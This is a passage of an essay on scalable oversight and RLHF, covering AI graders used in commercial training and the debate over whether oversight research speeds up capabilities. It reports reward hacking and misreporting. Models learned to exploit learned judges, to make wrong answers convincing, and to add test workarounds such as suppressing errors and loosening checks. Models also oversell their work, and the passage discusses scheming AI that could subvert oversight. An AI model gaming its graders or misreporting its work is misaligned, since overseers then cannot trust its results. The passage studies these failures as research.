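A small experiment shows how this can happen. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) rewarded a model partly for fluent text, nearly correct answers and signs of good reasoning, such as length, mathematical symbols and words that mark steps. It solved 28% of grade-school problems, compared with 40% for a model rewarded mainly for exact answers. The first model soon did well on the easy parts of the reward, such as fluency, while its accuracy lagged. Each model was trained only once and tested on only 100 problems, so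 the difference could be due to chance.

In debate, an opponent takes over part of the rubric's job, because it can raise an objection that nobody wrote down in advance. In self-play, a model trains by debating a copy of itself. If the judge gives answer A a probability *J* of being right, the rewards for defending A and B might be

$$r_A = J - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad r_B = \tfrac{1}{2} - J,$$

so an impressive style earns nothing if both sides have it.

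Some evidence suggests that this kind of training helps the judge as well as the debaters. Kirchner and colleagues cite 2023 work by Radhakrishnan, who trained both debaters and judges by supervised learning. The debaters became more convincing and the judges more accurate. But Kirchner and colleagues add that most such research uses questions about stories. As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters may have helped partly by quoting a text that the judge hadn't read.

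### When the grader becomes the target

A higher score after training doesn't show that the grader was accurate. According to Yang and colleagues, even random rewards, or rewards for correct formatting alone, have improved test scores in some settings, because the training brought out what the model already knew. They therefore treat the model's capability and the accuracy of its feedback as separate things to measure.

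Models can also learn to exploit flaws in learned graders during training. The survey describes language-model judges that rewarded replies consisting only of punctuation, or of a stock phrase that sounds like the start of careful reasoning. People would notice these tricks quickly, but a 2026 experiment by Zhou, also described in the survey, found one that is harder to notice. A model trained against a judge with no reference answer learned to make its wrong answers more convincing, without being right more often. Models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on human approval similarly learned to convince hurried human evaluators that wrong answers were right. In Zhou's experiment, the wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, so adding a second judge from another company may not solve the problem.

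A grader generally does more harm by accepting bad work than by rejecting good work. Rejecting good work mostly slows learning, since the generator can usually earn its reward with another good attempt. But if the grader accepts bad work, the generator can repeat it. The survey reports that if these mistakes follow a pattern, training can get stuck at a mediocre level or collapse.

Long training makes the problem worse when the generator and the grader share their errors. For example, one method rewards a model for matching its own most common answer. Accuracy often rises at first, since the common answer is usually right. With longer training, accuracy can fall while the reward stays high, and the model may end up giving the same template answer to every question.

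SPELL, a system whose verifier learned from the majority of its own verdicts, had a similar problem. Errors accumulated until the verifier accepted every answer. The developers prevented this by testing changes to the verifier on questions whose answers a program could check. Such questions could also keep a grader of research plans from accepting everything, but they can't show whether the grader still recognizes a good plan.

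## What developers have done with these methods

RLHF is the only oversight method that has gone all the way from safety research to mass use. Researchers worried about alignment developed it, and about five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Since then, developers have replaced many of the human judges with AI systems, which now grade the outputs of other models, and sometimes their own, in commercial training.

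### RLHF before ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) says he always expected simple versions to run into trouble. People find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could do sudden, irreversible harm. He hoped to fix these weaknesses with methods such as amplification. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they weren't interested in the deeper problems. Amplification and debate also learn from expensive feedback, so researchers had to get training on such feedback working first.

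Christiano considered using a program to simulate the human judge when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him to use real people. In the experiments that followed, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Geoffrey Irving joined the same year, planning to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. His team completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that became InstructGPT.

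InstructGPT showed in 2022 how much a product could gain. Labelers preferred even its smallest version to GPT-3, and when both models were full size they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. It also made things up about half as often when working from a given text (21% against 41%). The computation for RLHF on the full-size model, measured in petaflop/s-days, was a small fraction of what pretraining had taken:

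$$\frac{60}{3640} \approx 1.6\%.$$

Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% was higher because it covered the whole cost of development.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it in much the same way on conversations. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a faster-growing consumer internet app. Its users wanted an assistant that followed instructions and didn't invent facts, which the alignment researchers had also been trying to build.

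### How much RLHF sped up AI

Christiano still defends the work. He thinks it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions. Most people won't care about a speculative failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF and models have plenty of ordinary failures to fix. Once RLHF exists, researchers can observe where it fails instead of arguing about it. They also gain experience making complicated proposals work, which they will need even if future methods are quite different.

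The main objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, so their work should account for only a small part of total progress. He adds that holding RLHF back would have created an *overhang*, a period in which models could do far more than people realized, and that progress would then have been slower at first and more abrupt later. He also prefers high spending on AI early, because that leaves less room for a sudden increase later, when the systems are more dangerous. One commenter objects that an overhang is harmful only if everyone rushes forward once they notice it, and that it would be better to agree not to rush.

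In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put total investment at $200 to 500 billion, so the increase would be 2 to 5%. Christiano could accept that figure, but the two still disagreed about how much time it represented.

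| Who | What they were estimating | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thinks the money that followed ChatGPT went more directly toward general AI than most investment does. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He worried particularly about companies as large as Microsoft and Google joining in, because he thought they were less careful than the leading laboratories and would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation, since they can bear its costs more easily than smaller competitors.

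To get from ChatGPT to RLHF research, we need two more numbers. Let *T* be the time by which ChatGPT brought powerful AI closer, *s* the share of that effect that depended on RLHF, and *q* the share of RLHF's contribution that nobody else would have supplied in time. The research then accounts for

$$T \times s \times q.$$

Habryka thought *s* was at least a half. If *s* and *q* are both a half and *T* is 12 weeks, the research brought powerful AI three weeks closer. Christiano thought ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, which makes *s* small. If *s* is 10%, *q* is a half and *T* is two and a half weeks, the research brought powerful AI less than a day closer. The values of *q* and the 10% are invented, but they show that most of the disagreement could be about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF.

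Several products offered evidence on that question, none of it clean:

- OpenAI trained one model, text-davinci-002, on demonstrations and on outputs that reviewers had rated highly. It trained the next, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, the two models may also have differed in their pretraining data.
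- Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka believed, relying on another writer's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he considered the result commercially unusable. Another participant answered that Sydney repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF did, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. It also read web pages, which users could write in order to manipulate it.
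- Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on fine-tuning and prompts. Its underlying models may have had RLHF too.

Habryka's better argument may be that a large company cares less about average quality than about avoiding embarrassment. Reinforcement learning lets a developer penalize whatever the model does wrong, whereas examples of good conversations mostly show it what to do right. A commenter with a similar view guessed that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but prevented many more bad ones. If so, RLHF made the product fit to sell by preventing bad answers, which is also the effect that looks most like alignment.

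Christiano conceded one weakness in his case. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could so have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that worked on small models. He also thought the strongest criticism of people like himself was that they had helped train language models, rather than that they had worked on RLHF.

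### AI feedback in production

RLHF still needs people to supply comparisons. In December 2022, Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, which replaces many of their judgments with a written list of principles and a model that applies them. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a provocative request, criticizes its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
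2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses which one fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning does the rest.

For Constitutional AI, people wrote the principles but did not label any answers as harmful or harmless. In Anthropic's tests, the resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained with RLHF and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, because it explained its objections instead of just refusing. Anthropic later used the method for Claude, its commercial assistant. The researchers wanted AI help with supervision partly because they expected models to become too capable for people to supervise alone. But people could already judge most of these answers, so the method showed that AI feedback could make judging cheaper and reduce the alignment tax, not that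 it could supervise such models.

Other developers soon used AI feedback for general quality. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 cites Constitutional AI as the basis for its approach, in which DeepSeek-V3 votes on answers that no program can check. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a similar method for its Kimi K2 model, which compares its own answers against a rubric for tasks such as creative writing. To keep the model's judgment accurate, Moonshot also trains it as a critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that the skill carries over to tasks without them.

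The most detailed account is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. It describes a model with about a trillion parameters, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and a smaller one called Flash. Xiaomi presents the work as a step toward "recursive self-improvement", meaning models that keep extending their own abilities through exploration and feedback. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for Pro, including about $330,000 (12.7%) on grading. During this training, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

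Xiaomi chose a different kind of grader for each kind of work. For office tasks, such as analyzing documents and preparing reports, the grader uses a rubric of yes-or-no items. Programs check definite facts, such as a value in a database, and an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 judges the rest. Another agent reviews the rubrics for any that reject good work or accept incomplete work, and Xiaomi tests the rubrics with solutions that look correct but aren't. For website design, the grader first checks that the page works and follows the instructions, then compares all the attempts at the same task and picks out those that are clearly better or worse.

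Xiaomi preferred exact checks when they were available. In the cybersecurity tasks, an agent had to trigger a particular bug. Language models judging the same attempt gave different verdicts across runs, so Xiaomi used a program that compares the type and location of the crash with those of the known bug.

Coding tasks made up, with competitive programming, 68% of the training, and they already had tests. But tests give the same score to careful work and to an ugly workaround. For some easier tasks, agents studied several attempts and wrote a rubric in advance, and the reward became

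$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behavior}}.$$

*R*_test is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, so a program that fails gets no reward, however well written it is. The other two scores rate the finished code and how the agent worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes.

For most of the other coding tasks, a grader compares the attempts during training. Suppose a model makes four attempts and two pass. Reinforcement learning measures each attempt against the group average of 0.5, so the two passes get +0.5 each and the two failures −0.5 each. Now suppose the grader gives one passing solution full marks and the other half marks. If *Aᵢ* is the original advantage of passing attempt *i* and *fᵢ* its quality, the new advantage is

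$$A_i' = f_i A_i \times \frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j},$$

with both sums over the passing attempts. The better solution gets +0.67 and the worse one +0.33. They still add up to 1, so the model learns as much from success as before, but more of it from the better program.

Xiaomi trained the smaller model on code with and without this grader. Without it, the model took more and more steps and often ran out of space, and its pass rate stopped improving steadily. With it, the pass rate kept rising through training step 52, while the number of steps the model took stayed about the same. Audits of the code found that the model trained without the grader had increasingly added workarounds to get past the tests, such as suppressing error messages, loosening checks and changing settings for the evaluation. The model trained with the grader made smaller changes that kept to the request.

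Here the same grader made training more productive and discouraged the model from gaming its tests, roughly the combination that the designers of scalable oversight had hoped for. But this was one pair of runs, judged by the company that developed the method. The grader also compared finished programs using tests it could run, which is much easier than judging work that no one can understand.

Agents in *MiMo-V2.6* also cheated in ways similar to those in the April 2026 experiment with automated researchers. When asked to repair an old version of a program, some downloaded a newer version and copied the fix. Xiaomi blocked network access, deleted leftover files that revealed solutions, and had a separate agent search for more loopholes until it found none. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about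 500 per step. Any cheating the graders missed would have earned its full reward.

Debate and amplification were meant to have AI systems help a person judge. In Xiaomi's system, agents write many of the rubrics, other agents correct them, and a version of the model itself applies them. A developer can save a lot of human labor this way and still get better software, as long as tests catch the worst mistakes. But as the model does more of the judging, the result provides less evidence about whether a person could have supervised the model.

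### Reports of a "universal verifier"

In the summer of 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a "universal verifier", which its headline called the company's "secret weapon". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarized leaked information, the verifier automatically rates a model's answers, even for subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had reportedly also used it for the experimental model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had suggested that this reinforcement learning system could become the basis for artificial general intelligence.

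One language model reportedly uses various sources to check and grade another's answers. A grader with more time, more information and better tools than the model it grades could approximate a perfect judge, at least on questions where looking things up helps. It is less clear how research would determine whether a story is good.

The description resembles OpenAI's prover-verifier games, from a paper released in July 2024 and covered in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researchers pit two AI models against each other* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reported that human evaluators made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only to be correct as when judging solutions from the games. If the universal verifier grew out of this research, OpenAI turned a method for making answers easier to check into one for making models more capable.

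But nobody outside OpenAI has established that it did. In the forum post *proverestimator's shortform*, proverestimator asked whether OpenAI's verifier might resemble both prover-verifier games and the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Proverestimator also noted that prover-estimator debate examines only the disputed parts of an argument, whereas the verifier seemed to check every step. Another reader thought the reports described only a language model used as a judge, and found this rather underwhelming.

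OpenAI confirmed in the August 2025 documentation for GPT-5 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the reports but would also be true if the universal verifier didn't exist. That November, DeepSeekMath-V2's developers published how they trained its verifier, which is better evidence that such a system is feasible. Their account doesn't show whether OpenAI used the same method, or how well either verifier would work on creative writing.

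### What laboratories publish

The universal verifier became known through the press, which raises the question of whether laboratories deliberately withhold such work. In an online discussion about sharing safety research, one participant wrote that scalable oversight seemed to be a large part of the laboratories' safety work, and that they probably don't want to publish it by default because it is also quite useful for capabilities. Another participant agreed that work with both uses is hard to handle and suggested that a trusted intermediary could decide which details were safe to share.

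The participant inferred this from the laboratories' incentives and offered it as an impression. It is plausible, because a laboratory that can reward good research plans or good legal advice has an ability its competitors want, whatever its reasons for developing it.

However, laboratories have published a great deal of this research. OpenAI published its work on critiques, weak-to-strong generalization and prover-verifier games, and Anthropic released the code and data from its April 2026 study. DeepSeek and Xiaomi described their graders while advertising more capable models, and Xiaomi also released training environments and software so that others could build on them. These publications suggest that a method's usefulness for capabilities is not enough to stop laboratories from publishing it.

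Developers may still have kept the best parts of their oversight research unpublished. Outsiders see only the papers a laboratory releases and don't know how many it withholds. Even a confirmed case of secrecy would be hard to interpret, because companies also keep quiet about pretraining data and model sizes, which have nothing to do with oversight. A laboratory may also publish less on a subject because the people who cared about it have left. Leike and Kirchner, for example, both worked on oversight at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. Better evidence that companies withhold oversight research for its capability value would be an internal policy or a former employee's account of a particular paper the company held back for that reason.

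### Whether developers would have found the methods anyway

The hardest quantity to observe is *q*, the share of RLHF's contribution that nobody else would have supplied in time. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who liked making useful things, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

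Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because safety had motivated Schulman too. He also pointed out that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Habryka wanted an example of a team that had adopted RLHF without any connection to the people who had promoted it for safety reasons. By the time ChatGPT had made the method famous, such a team was impossible to find.

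The later spread of AI graders has the same problem. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi evidently found model graders worth paying for to improve their products. But DeepSeek took its approach from Constitutional AI, so its example shows that a developer will adopt a published method of this kind, not that it would have invented one. Expert iteration, which trains a network to imitate its own slower search, does suggest that capability researchers can reach similar ideas independently. However, it was designed for a board game with clear rules, and adapting it to judge essays would have taken further work.

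One reader argued that the safety researchers who worked on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they were responsible for its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or in a different way still matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in science and engineering. If others would not have developed RLHF, the harm has to be weighed against the good.

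If another team would have built RLHF a year later without the safety researchers, then the researchers brought forward its commercial effects by a year, along with the oversight research that depended on it. If the delay would have been only a month, both effects are smaller. Arguing that RLHF was inevitable therefore reduces both the blame and the credit, unless the other team would have done it differently. Christiano thought this could happen, because product teams might have settled for cruder fixes that offered no way to change what the model was rewarded for. The safety researchers might also have spent the extra year on problems that companies had no reason to solve.

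## What researchers argue about the label

Researchers who disagree about whether scalable oversight is safety research have mostly argued in forum posts and comments. The evidence here is expert opinion, but much of it depends on predictions that experiments or events could prove wrong.

### A survey of alignment researchers

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from September 2024, reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". The researchers also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and expected significantly more hostility to capabilities than the survey found.

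For a random sample of 100 people, the margin of error on the 70% figure would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 9 \text{ percentage points},$$

so chance alone would not explain the majority. But the post doesn't describe how the researchers were chosen. People who live on alignment grants have a stake in the answer, and a sample of them probably leaves out most of the staff who develop oversight methods inside AI companies.

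The wording matters more, because almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A researcher could therefore disagree with the statement and still oppose a project with an even chance of a large advance. Neither statement mentions oversight. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers reject a blanket ban, but little evidence of what they think of debate or amplification. To learn that, someone would have to describe particular projects to them and ask how much acceleration they would accept.

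The post goes further than its respondents did, arguing for a search for techniques that make AI safer and also so much more capable that every competitor has to adopt them. It gives RLHF as an early and imperfect example. One commenter objected that "alignment tax" can mean the average effect of alignment work on how useful AI is, or how much harder it is to build a safe AI that could transform the world than a dangerous one. Alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe AI of that kind remained much harder to build, so better chatbots would be no reason for optimism about the systems that matter most. The authors accepted the distinction and said they wanted techniques that would help with the harder problem too.

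Another commenter doubted that RLHF was a good example. Raters reward answers for being both helpful and harmless, and the commercial gain may come entirely from helpfulness. A developer could test this by training the same model twice, once with raters who ignore harmlessness. If that version were more capable, training for harmlessness would have a positive alignment tax.

### Krueger's objection

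David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, has argued that the label depends on what we think people should build. Advocates of scalable oversight often use the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions no person could evaluate. Krueger thinks nobody should build one. He would limit AI to simpler behavior that people feel competent to judge, unaided or with conventional tools, and would seek broad agreement against anything more ambitious.

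If developers kept to that limit, they would have little need for a way to train AI on work that people can't judge. The method would mainly help someone who wanted to break the agreement. Krueger writes that, from this point of view, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research".

Krueger's conclusion follows from his premise, but developers haven't accepted the premise. Xiaomi, for example, already uses AI graders to reward its models for work that people mostly don't check. While this continues, better oversight affects what these systems learn to do. His label would fit much better if an agreement took hold, even though the methods would be the same.

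Krueger does allow one use within his limit. A company could have people judge a system first without AI help and then with it, and deploy the system only if both verdicts are favorable. Let *m*₁ be the share of dangerous systems that people approve without help, and *m*₂ the share they approve with it. Then

$$\Pr[\text{both approve} \mid \text{dangerous}] \le \min(m_1, m_2).$$

Suppose a company approves a system only if people judge it safe both on their own and with an assistant's help. If people miss 30% of dangerous systems alone and 10% with help, at most 10% get through, and only 3% if the two kinds of mistake are independent. Even if the assistant is malicious and talks people into approving everything, 30% get through, the same as without an assistant. But the company will reject more safe systems, and the 30% limit holds only for work that people can partly judge on their own.

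One commenter pointed out that Krueger's alternative would also advance capabilities. Krueger had written that even simple behavior would probably require models that learn from fewer human judgments, because there isn't enough human labor to supervise them otherwise. Every developer wants models that learn from less data. The commenter saw some advance in capabilities as a drawback of doing safety research, since work that avoids it altogether usually has little connection to machine learning. Krueger largely agreed, but he still preferred a norm of doing less ambitious things properly to attempting the most ambitious things and then trying to make them safe.

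### The missing base case

In a later addition to his post, Krueger said that his main worry was circular reasoning rather than capability. Supporters of scalable oversight argue that a new system is safe because a safe assistant helped supervise it. But a similar argument is needed to show that the assistant is safe, and another for whatever helped supervise the assistant.

The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, which needs a first case and a rule for getting from each case to the next. Suppose each system can be safe only if the one before it was. The probabilities then multiply, as in the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied, except that the safety of the first assistant is also uncertain. If researchers are 70% sure the first assistant is safe, and each of five steps preserves safety 95% of the time, they can be only 54% sure the last system is safe. Even if every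 step were certain to preserve safety, they would be only 70% sure. Krueger thinks nobody yet knows how to build a safe first assistant.

In theory, the base case for amplification is a person working alone, with an untrained model. But developers start with a pretrained model that has already learned a great deal, including how people judge things. Debate doesn't need to start with an honest debater if training makes honesty the winning strategy.

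A developer could also start with a model too weak to deceive the people checking it. If researchers tried hard to train such a model to fool its checkers and kept failing, Krueger's objection would be much weaker. The later steps may be harder, judging by the low success rates that Engels and colleagues predicted.

Without a base case, a developer can still use an assistant's judgments to train a better product, but those judgments are poor evidence that the product is safe. This is a reason to call the work capabilities research.

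### Larger models or more useful ones

Someone else replied that Krueger was worried about the wrong thing, because the danger comes from having an AI smart enough to run a company, whether or not anybody gives it the job. On this view, keeping such a system on simple tasks offers little protection if it has hidden goals. Anyone with access could fine-tune it for something else, and a small quirk in its behavior might be enough to cause a disaster.

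The commenter thought it would be especially bad if developers kept training smarter systems but could fine-tune them only on results they could measure, because the systems would then become very good at predicting and manipulating the measurements. The commenter preferred norms against building models that smart. But making a model of a given size more useful might well reduce the risk of deception, presumably because people could get the same work out of a less capable system.

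Krueger answered that the two norms don't conflict, since both depend on people being worried enough and able to coordinate. He also thought the training procedure mattered, and that agents might not appear for a long time if nobody used reinforcement learning or similar methods. Another participant described a shortcut in which someone asks a model that only answers questions for the best next action toward a goal, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. Krueger conceded that somebody would build agents even if others held back. Developers have since built them, including the coding agents discussed earlier.

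The reply to Krueger assumes that a model's danger depends much more on its size than on its later training. Evidence since then makes that doubtful. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning made the same model much better at long programming tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that leading models often oversell their work and downplay problems, and sometimes cheat on difficult tasks. He suspects the main cause is reinforcement learning in which hard-to-check work is graded poorly. If he is right, later training can make a model both more capable and less trustworthy without making it larger.

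But his explanation also supports oversight research, because if it is right, better grading should reduce the misbehavior. Researchers could test this by training copies of one pretrained model with graders of different quality, then measuring how capable and how deceptive each copy is. If the copy with the best grader did better work and deceived people less, that would support the reply to Krueger. Better work combined with more skillful deception would be strong evidence against it.

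Making models more useful reduces risk only if developers respond by settling for smaller models. If they spend the extra revenue on larger models, the safety benefit disappears.

### Whether capability researchers would do it anyway

Another commenter agreed that alignment researchers should mostly avoid scalable oversight, but for a different reason. The commenter argued that as models improve, companies will have strong incentives to find ways of training them beyond human level, and will make this a top priority as soon as it looks feasible. Alignment researchers would only be starting early on work that speeds up AI, and would have less time for safety work that companies will neglect. The commenter made an exception for supervising judgments about human values, such as what contributes to a person's wellbeing.

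Krueger used the same prediction to reach the opposite conclusion. The argument "If we don't, someone else will" can be used to justify working on oversight, but he warned people to use it with extreme caution. It can hold for years and then suddenly fail, for example when a field is close to adopting a norm and one person's refusal could make a difference. It may also fail at different times for different kinds of research.

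If other people would do the work anyway, doing it causes less harm and brings less benefit, as the dispute over RLHF showed. A skeptic used this point to pose a dilemma in a later discussion of which safety projects to fund. If a method such as debate improves the feedback that models learn from, companies will use it without any push from safety researchers. If it doesn't improve their products, they won't use it, because the evidence that it reduces risk is too weak. The skeptic would make an exception for methods that are too difficult for capability researchers to bother developing, but that they will adopt once someone else has made them work.

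A researcher working on debate thought debate might be such a method. It involves many small design choices, and training several models against each other is expensive. The two also argued about MONA, a method that trains a model on an overseer's approval of each step instead of on long-term results. Suppose a coding model trained on results learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. When the programs fail months later, the company decides that nobody can anticipate everything. A model trained with MONA might have produced fewer of these failures. But the company's first attempt to use MONA would probably go badly unless somebody had already worked out how overseers should give their approval.

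Companies' actions so far support the skeptic's view of graders. DeepSeek and Xiaomi developed elaborate AI graders to improve their products, although DeepSeek also drew on published safety research. None of the commercial systems discussed earlier is known to have been trained through debate. That could mean debate isn't useful enough, or that it is too hard to develop without help. A public demonstration that debate improves a product would help decide between these explanations. If companies that had failed to develop the method themselves adopted it soon afterwards, the debate researcher would have been right.

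The exception for human values depends on keeping methods for supervising values separate from methods for supervising everything else, which probably can't be done. Wen and colleagues' method of searching for consistent labels worked on helpfulness, mathematics and factual claims, and the best method from Anthropic's April 2026 study carried over from chatbot preferences to mathematics. A technique for learning from judgments about wellbeing could be useful for almost anything, even if the judgments themselves might be useful only for questions about wellbeing. Defending the exception would require finding a method that works well on moral questions and fails on code.

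### Judging research by several risks

Part of the disagreement comes from loose definitions. If being aligned means doing what the user intends, a chess program becomes better aligned whenever it wins more games, because its user wants it to win. If capability means whatever makes AI more useful, most alignment work counts as capability work.

One alignment researcher accepted the second point but said alignment would still be a very small part of capability. Faster chips, better programming libraries and new network designs all make AI more useful without changing what it is trying to do. The researcher also argued that developers could profit from an AI that had no concern for anyone, as long as they could control it. The market may never pay for that concern, so on this view safety researchers should work on problems like this, which would otherwise go unsolved.

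A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that "safety" and "capabilities" are the wrong categories because people really want to know which research is good for humanity. Scalable oversight gives AI more accurate feedback, which makes it less likely to learn goals that conflict with human ones. It also makes AI more profitable, which could bring forward other dangers, such as misuse, arms races and deceptive systems. The commenter proposed judging each line of research by its effects on all these risks, and calling it safety research if it does more good than most alternatives.

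When the risks are small, their changes roughly add up:

$$\Delta R \approx \Delta r_{\text{feedback}} + \Delta r_{\text{misuse}} + \Delta r_{\text{arms race}} + \cdots$$

In an invented example, better oversight lowers the risk of a catastrophe from bad feedback by 2 percentage points and raises the risks from misuse and arms races by half a point each, so total risk falls by 1 point. If the other two risks each rose by 1.5 points, total risk would rise by 1 point.

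The proposal's question is better than asking which label applies, but the proposal is practical only if someone can estimate the effects. Christiano and Habryka discussed ChatGPT at length and still disagreed widely about how much closer it had brought powerful AI. Experts who differ this much could easily disagree about whether the total goes up or down. The proposal would be much more useful if estimates agreed more closely and later events confirmed them.

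### Speeding up the abilities that alignment needs

In 2026, researchers began to argue about whether to advance some capabilities deliberately for the sake of safety. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February by Greenblatt and Stastny, discusses how a developer could eventually hand safety work over to AI. The AI would do nearly all the work of building its successors, making strategic decisions and managing outside threats. Greenblatt and Stastny think this would be very risky and would much rather have more time, but they think it may be the best option for a developer in a great hurry.

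They would hand over safety work to AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming. These systems would still need good judgment on questions where feedback is poor or absent, such as messy conceptual research and long-term strategy. Companies may neglect these abilities, so Redwood Research suggests speeding up their development. The aim is for AI to be able to automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones, although "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

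We can write the trade-off as a calculation. Suppose AI will be able to automate safety work at time *S* and will reach a dangerous milestone at time *D*. A research project brings *S* forward by *a* months and *D* forward by *b* months. The time between the two becomes

$$(D-b)-(S-a) = (D-S) + (a-b).$$

If *a* is 6 and *b* is 2, AI adds four months for safety work before the milestone. But people have two months less for everything they were trying to finish before *D*.

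A forum post from July 2026 criticizes this whole family of proposals, though it doesn't answer Greenblatt and Stastny point by point. Its author thinks *b* will be too close to *a*. AI is bad at alignment research partly because it reasons poorly about messy questions and is unreliable when there is no right answer to check against, and these weaknesses also hold back AI development. Even a narrow technique can have effects beyond its intended use. Telling a model to think step by step seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Training on logic puzzles has also improved performance on unrelated mathematics tests.

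The author also worries that everyone else loses months they need to campaign for a pause, raise money for a new alignment technique and develop ways to verify how companies use their chips. Better AI might help with some of this, but AI companies would have the best models and the most computing power, and could use them to lobby against a pause.

Finally, the author doubts that ability is the obstacle to a handover. Even if AI could do excellent alignment research, people would have to trust it, and current models flatter users and can be dishonest. Working directly on trustworthiness might therefore help a handover as much, with less acceleration. A commenter on Greenblatt's April post was more worried about ability. The commenter argued that untrustworthiness shows up on easy tasks, whereas a model that seems well aligned but can't do hard alignment research may produce solutions that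 only look good.

The July author said they would change their mind if they saw examples of researchers improving a narrow ability in language models without finding a technique that also worked elsewhere. Someone could look for such examples now by training a model on philosophical arguments and testing whether it also gets better at planning experiments for AI development. The author also noticed that supporters of these projects tend to say progress on conceptual reasoning would be easy because companies ignore it, but also that a small project could hardly speed up AI because companies have already tried everything easy. These claims conflict if conceptual reasoning overlaps with the abilities used in AI development.

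People also disagree about whether companies will neglect these abilities. A reader of *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* praised the post for considering useful capabilities that are "unsatisfied by the market". In another discussion, someone expected the market to provide them, since ordinary science requires conceptual work too. Greenblatt's April predictions fall between these views. He gave a 70% chance that the misbehavior he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own, but thought similar problems would very likely persist on questions where even experts disagree about the answer. If commercial models become reliable on such questions without help from safety researchers, there will be much less reason to speed up these abilities.

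Even if the abilities improve, the safety benefit depends on how companies respond. According to one sympathetic analysis, a company with better conceptual reasoning could stop at a smaller model, which would be less able and probably less inclined to scheme. But a company that trains until a fixed date regardless would end up with a more capable model, which might also be better at scheming.

### How far oversight can go

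Greenblatt disagrees with the July author about whether to accelerate certain abilities, but he also has reservations about scalable oversight. He considers it a good research direction and is fairly optimistic that it can help people oversee AI somewhat smarter than themselves, but he doubts that debate or amplification would work on arbitrarily powerful systems. He thinks researchers should focus on systems around human level or somewhat above it, and should test whether an AI could subvert the oversight if it tried.

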